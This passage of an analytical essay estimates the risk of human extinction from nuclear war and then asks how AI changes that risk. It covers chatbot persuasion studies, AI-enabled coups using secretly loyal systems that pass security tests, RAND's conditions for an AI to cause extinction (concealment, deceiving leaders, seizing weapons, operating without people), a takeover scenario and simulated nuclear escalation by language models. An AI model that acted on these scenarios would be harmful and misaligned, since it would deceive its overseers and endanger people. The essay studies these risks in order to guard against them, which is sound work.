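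A small population would also face natural dangers for a long time. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long humans and their close relatives have existed, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, survivors who took 10,000 years to rebuild would have about a 1 percent chance of dying out from natural causes. The risk could be higher for people who had lost modern technology without learning the skills of their ancestors. Still, for most of human history the population was no more than a few million, which is some evidence that small populations can last.

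A more serious worry is that one disaster could bring on others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* describes how even a limited nuclear war could set off failures in food, water, power and finance far from the explosions, overwhelming governments. Disease would spread among hungry and displaced people, and survivors might be unable to organise a defence against a later threat. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a world too damaged by nuclear war to divert an asteroid. They think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other dangers. They call extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters together.

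The failures that the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes would be worst in cities, which depend on daily deliveries. People in remote farming communities would suffer from losing medicine, fuel and tools, but they could survive without a banking system or a power grid. Cascading failures therefore seem much more likely to add to the deaths than to kill the last survivors.

The greater danger to those survivors is something that affects all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 separate groups each had a 5 percent chance of lasting. If their fates were independent, the chance that all would die out would be about 0.6 percent. But suppose instead that there was an even chance of a winter too severe for any group to last, and that each group otherwise had a 10 percent chance. Each group's overall chance would still be 5 percent, but the chance that all would die out would be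 about 50 percent. A large number of scattered groups is therefore reassuring only if at least some places would stay habitable. Xia's results for Australia and New Zealand are the best evidence that they would.

That evidence comes from models, which may have missed something. No study models soot, fallout, ozone loss, disease and the collapse of trade together, and nobody has ever observed a nuclear winter. As with the risk calculations that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg criticised, the chance that the models are badly wrong could be much larger than the chance of extinction if they are right. But the models could also overstate the danger, as the Los Alamos team believes they do. To cause extinction, an effect that the models missed or underestimated would have to make conditions deadly everywhere, including far from any explosion, and nobody has described a plausible one.

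### What forecasters think

Since the models cannot give a probability of extinction, several researchers have asked people to estimate one. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. That figure covers a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so Ord's estimate for extinction alone must be lower. Ord says such figures are meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

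The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a larger group of 169 people, made up of specialists in particular dangers and superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting world events. They made forecasts, discussed them for months and tried to change one another's minds. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Sandberg and Bostrom had also surveyed experts about nuclear war at a conference in Oxford in 2008.

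| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | Extinction from nuclear war | By 2100 | 1% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | Next 100 years | About 0.1% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of nuclear war | By 2100 | 0.074% |
| Tournament, nuclear specialists | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of nuclear war | By 2100 | 0.55% |

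These estimates are easy to confuse with much higher ones for nuclear attacks in general. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a guide for people choosing a career, reports that some experts think a nuclear attack this century is more likely than not, but those forecasts include the use of a single weapon. Lists of estimates can also mix different outcomes. A reader commenting on *nuclear weapons problem profile*, a copy of the guide on a discussion forum, objects that some of the figures the guide lists as extinction risks are for any loss of humanity's long-term potential.

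Forecasters in the tournament also gave odds for smaller disasters, so their answers can be used to estimate how likely extinction would be after a large nuclear war. The typical superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the typical nuclear specialist gave 8 percent. Dividing the extinction estimates by these figures gives about 1 in 54 for the superforecasters and 1 in 15 for the specialists. These results are rough, because the typical answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

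Both results are higher than the 1 in 100 invented earlier for the last link. Using the specialists' 1 in 15 would raise the chain's total for 135 leaders from about 7 in 10 million to about 5 in a million, which is still very small.

The specialists' figure seems too high to me. It implies that one in fifteen wars on that scale would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. In the most pessimistic of the detailed famine studies, about a billion people are still alive after two years. The specialists may have been allowing for dangers that the models omit, which would be reasonable, but 1 in 15 is a large allowance. A contributor to *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, an online debate among people who study such risks, thinks even Ord's much lower estimate is too high and advises against treating nuclear war as a direct extinction risk.

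No track record can show whether the superforecasters or the specialists are right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, such as election results, and they have had no such feedback about extinction. The two groups' estimates still differed more than sevenfold after months of discussion.

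## What AI changes

Artificial intelligence could weaken these obstacles in two ways. Someone who wanted everyone dead could use it to win votes or to do work that people might refuse to do. An AI system could also be the attacker, with no human behind it. The first is more relevant to the argument so far, because most of the obstacles come from needing other people's cooperation, and AI might let one person manage with far fewer helpers.

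### How well AI persuades voters

Since 2025, several large experiments have had people discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation moved British adults' opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from AI did. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. The study covered nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 percentage points with every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. Tailoring the message seems to matter less than many people fear. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages adapted to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

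*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* tested short conversations with AI about real candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations moved voters more than political advertising usually does, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so a real campaign might get different results.

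AI also persuades people better than human experts do in typed conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. Each tried to change strangers' views on British policies in typed conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did, mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human length and speed, AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

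Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, some chatbots argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, a change that could easily be due to chance. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

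The covert chatbot had few chances to mention basic income, although the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested questions about money, and the share rose to 60 percent. Even if the whole effect came from that 60 percent, the effect on them was only about a sixth as large as that of the one open conversation.

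### What persuasion could do for a hidden aim

None of these experiments tried to win support for anything like human extinction. A candidate who wanted extinction would keep that secret and use AI in an ordinary campaign, as other candidates do. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages before the midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters.

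If a tenth of the voters in a primary had an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot just before voting, and it raised their support for a candidate by the same 21 points, the candidate would gain about 2 points overall. That could decide a close contest, but rivals could use the same technology, and few voters would spend 14 minutes typing to a campaign's chatbot. Opinions about well-known candidates are also likely to be firmer than opinions about basic income.

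Getting people to act is partly separate from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the approaches that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that produced signatures. One of the petition topics was nuclear disarmament, so AI could also recruit people to reduce the danger.

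A company that runs a popular chatbot has access to far more conversations than any candidate. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots already recommend candidates to people who ask about elections. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to whoever builds and controls the most persuasive systems. But crude attempts to steer users are easy to spot. Velez and colleagues give the example of the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Their results suggest that subtler steering has little effect. Open persuasion works better, but they expect it to be easier to regulate and more likely to put customers off.

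Conversations with voters also don't change what colleagues learn about a candidate over decades. But AI might weaken that part of the screening, because a campaign that used AI for planning and writing would need fewer senior aides, leaving fewer people in a position to notice that something was wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it could matter more than persuasion.

### Coups that need fewer people

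AI more seriously challenges the assumption that a leader needs other people to obey. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some have failed because those people refused. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

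In the simplest version, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI project might instead build systems that are secretly loyal to them. These systems would pass security tests, enter service with the armed forces and later act on the builder's behalf. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and gain such a lead in weapons, planning and hacking that nobody could resist them. All three scenarios assume AI that is more capable than people across a broad range of work, including military work.

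If that assumption holds, the main reason to expect refusal disappears. Officers would resist an order to kill everyone partly because they and their families want to live, and an AI system has no family in the cities an enemy would hit. In the invented figures used earlier, subordinates obey 1 time in 10. If machines always obeyed, the total for 135 leaders would rise tenfold, from about 7 in 10 million to about 7 in a million. A ruler with automated forces might also keep control after most people were dead, which no leader could do today, and could then go on killing survivors.

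An omnicidal person may not benefit much from AI. Most people who would attempt a coup with AI's help want to rule, and rulers need subjects, so the possibility of such a coup is a stronger reason to fear tyranny than extinction. The plotter would also have to trust the AI completely, since few people would be left to check it. The AI might refuse the order or turn out to be loyal to someone else.

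Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies adopt and enforce rules against helping anyone seize power, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several institutions. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

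These measures would restore some of the protection that human staff provide. But copies of one AI model are much less independent than people, and would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. Using models from several suppliers helps only if the models do not share the same weakness. A simpler protection for nuclear forces is to keep people in the jobs that pass on and carry out a launch order.

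### RAND's four requirements

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considered AI as the attacker. Its team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try. They worked out what an AI would need to cause extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

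The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways RAND considered AI might contribute to a nuclear war: a government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive leaders into launching, or it might gain control of weapons without permission. The RAND team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction, mainly because a nuclear war would leave survivors. It was less confident about the other two categories. It could not rule out extinction from pathogens, and it thought the climate scenario might disprove its hypothesis, though AI's role there was unclear.

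The team concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. The aim of causing human extinction
2. Control of the key physical systems
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of these was missing. The fourth is especially hard to achieve because the killing would shut down the power supplies and data centres an AI depends on, probably while isolated communities were still alive.

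A human could supply the first requirement, so an AI would not have to develop the aim of causing human extinction by itself. In April 2023 somebody gave an AI program known as ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, but it managed little more than web searches and posts on Twitter. A head of state could also supply part of the second requirement, so a leader who wanted to kill everyone and a capable AI might together come closer to meeting all four requirements than either would alone.

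RAND also concluded that extinction in any of the three categories would be implausible unless someone deliberately tried to cause it. If that is right, the risk from a nuclear war that a reckless leader starts for some other reason is lower than in the invented figures earlier, which gave every general war a 1 in 100 chance of leaving no survivors, whatever the leader's motive.

### An AI already in control

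The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND studied the wrong threat, because an AI could take power without first killing everyone. Once in control, it could take its time killing survivors. As an example of how few deaths a takeover can require, the Observatory cites the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about one in 8,000. The country then surrendered.

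The example exaggerates how easy it was, because a German army had already invaded the country and was threatening to bomb other cities. Most Dutch people could also expect to survive an occupation, and they would have had much less reason to surrender to someone who planned to kill them all. But the occupation supports the Observatory's wider point, because once the Germans controlled the country, they and their helpers deported and murdered about three-quarters of its Jews.

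The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an AI far more intelligent than the researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had examined. One reader replied that the critics should describe another method. The reader also argued that losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction. The answer was that whoever controls a population can make some of its members kill others, and does not have to do it quickly.

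RAND and its critics seem to be answering different questions. RAND asked whether an AI could destroy a world that people still ran, while the Observatory asked what could happen after people had lost control. The Observatory is right that scattered survivors would be little protection once control was lost. But taking control would be very difficult, and would require most of the abilities needed to cause extinction while people were still in charge, including persuasion, concealment and access to physical systems. Even an AI that ruled the world would need human workers until machines could replace them, which might delay extinction but would not prevent it.

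### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players chose simultaneously from a list of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

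| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield. The percentages are consistent with 14 plays for each model, so a single play changes them by about seven points. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, so Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war in the tournament.

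GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its plays without a deadline, but in every play with one. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the opponent back down, and opponents reduced their level of violence only about a quarter of the time.

The models escalated recklessly, but they did so to win or to avoid losing, not to kill everyone. Nobody could die in the game, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. These results are a good reason not to give such systems control of nuclear weapons, but they don't show that any government plans to.

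### Human control of nuclear weapons

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) repeats the widely reported claim that the models in Payne's study "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and displays of force. The individual models used nuclear weapons at lower rates. Singer's argument does not depend on the figure, because he thinks no government will let a machine make the decision.

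Singer gives several reasons. An opponent might manipulate the data such a system relied on, and the system would have no past nuclear war to learn from. Politicians are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

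Section 1638 of the American defence authorization act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Singer accepts that governments could change or ignore such rules. Biden has since left office, and neither commitment binds Russia, which has the largest arsenal.

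Singer thinks the greater danger is that AI makes humans more likely to start a war. Governments that fear falling permanently behind in AI may feel less secure and take more risks. Weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could leave leaders with less than ten minutes to decide. AI also makes deception easier, and Singer says that fabricated images and recordings have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. A cloned voice would help somebody attempting an indirect attack by making a hoax like the 2008 call to Pakistan's president more convincing. Officials who rang the other government to check would then need a reliable way to confirm who was speaking.

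A reader of the article raised two good objections. First, a leader might keep the decision but ask a very capable AI for advice. An adviser that never suggested a concession, like the models in Payne's games, could then influence the decision to launch without having the authority to make it. Second, a government might automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a strike if an attack destroyed its leadership, and North Korea's 2022 law provides for something similar.

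None of these commitments was designed to deal with an omnicidal leader, who could be the human in the loop. Against such a leader, it matters more that several people take part in the decision and that people, who can refuse, carry it out. A government could keep its promise of human control while automating every job below the president, which would remove the officers the current protection depends on.

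### RAND's requirements in late 2026

AI has improved quickly since RAND published its study in May 2025, and persuasion is probably the requirement it has come closest to meeting. Hackenburg and colleagues show that it can already be more persuasive than experts in typed conversation. But changing a stranger's mind about a policy for a few months is much easier than getting large numbers of people to help with a deadly project and keep it secret. The eight-week experiment also suggests that persuasion loses most of its effect when it has to stay hidden.

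Concealment is harder to judge. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The safety report appeared early in the year, so its assessment may already be out of date.

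AI still has limited control over the physical systems that matter most, and no government is known to have given it authority over nuclear weapons. Robots could give it more control over other systems. RAND has warned that if millions of robots come into use, a software update might be enough to make them serve a hostile AI.

Of these obstacles, the need for human maintenance holds up best. Power stations, data centres, chip factories and mines still depend on people, so an AI that killed those people would soon lose its own supplies. Ending that dependence would require machines that could build and repair one another and everything they relied on, as well as better software. Those machines would need factories and robots on an enormous scale, which would be much harder to hide than a more capable AI model.
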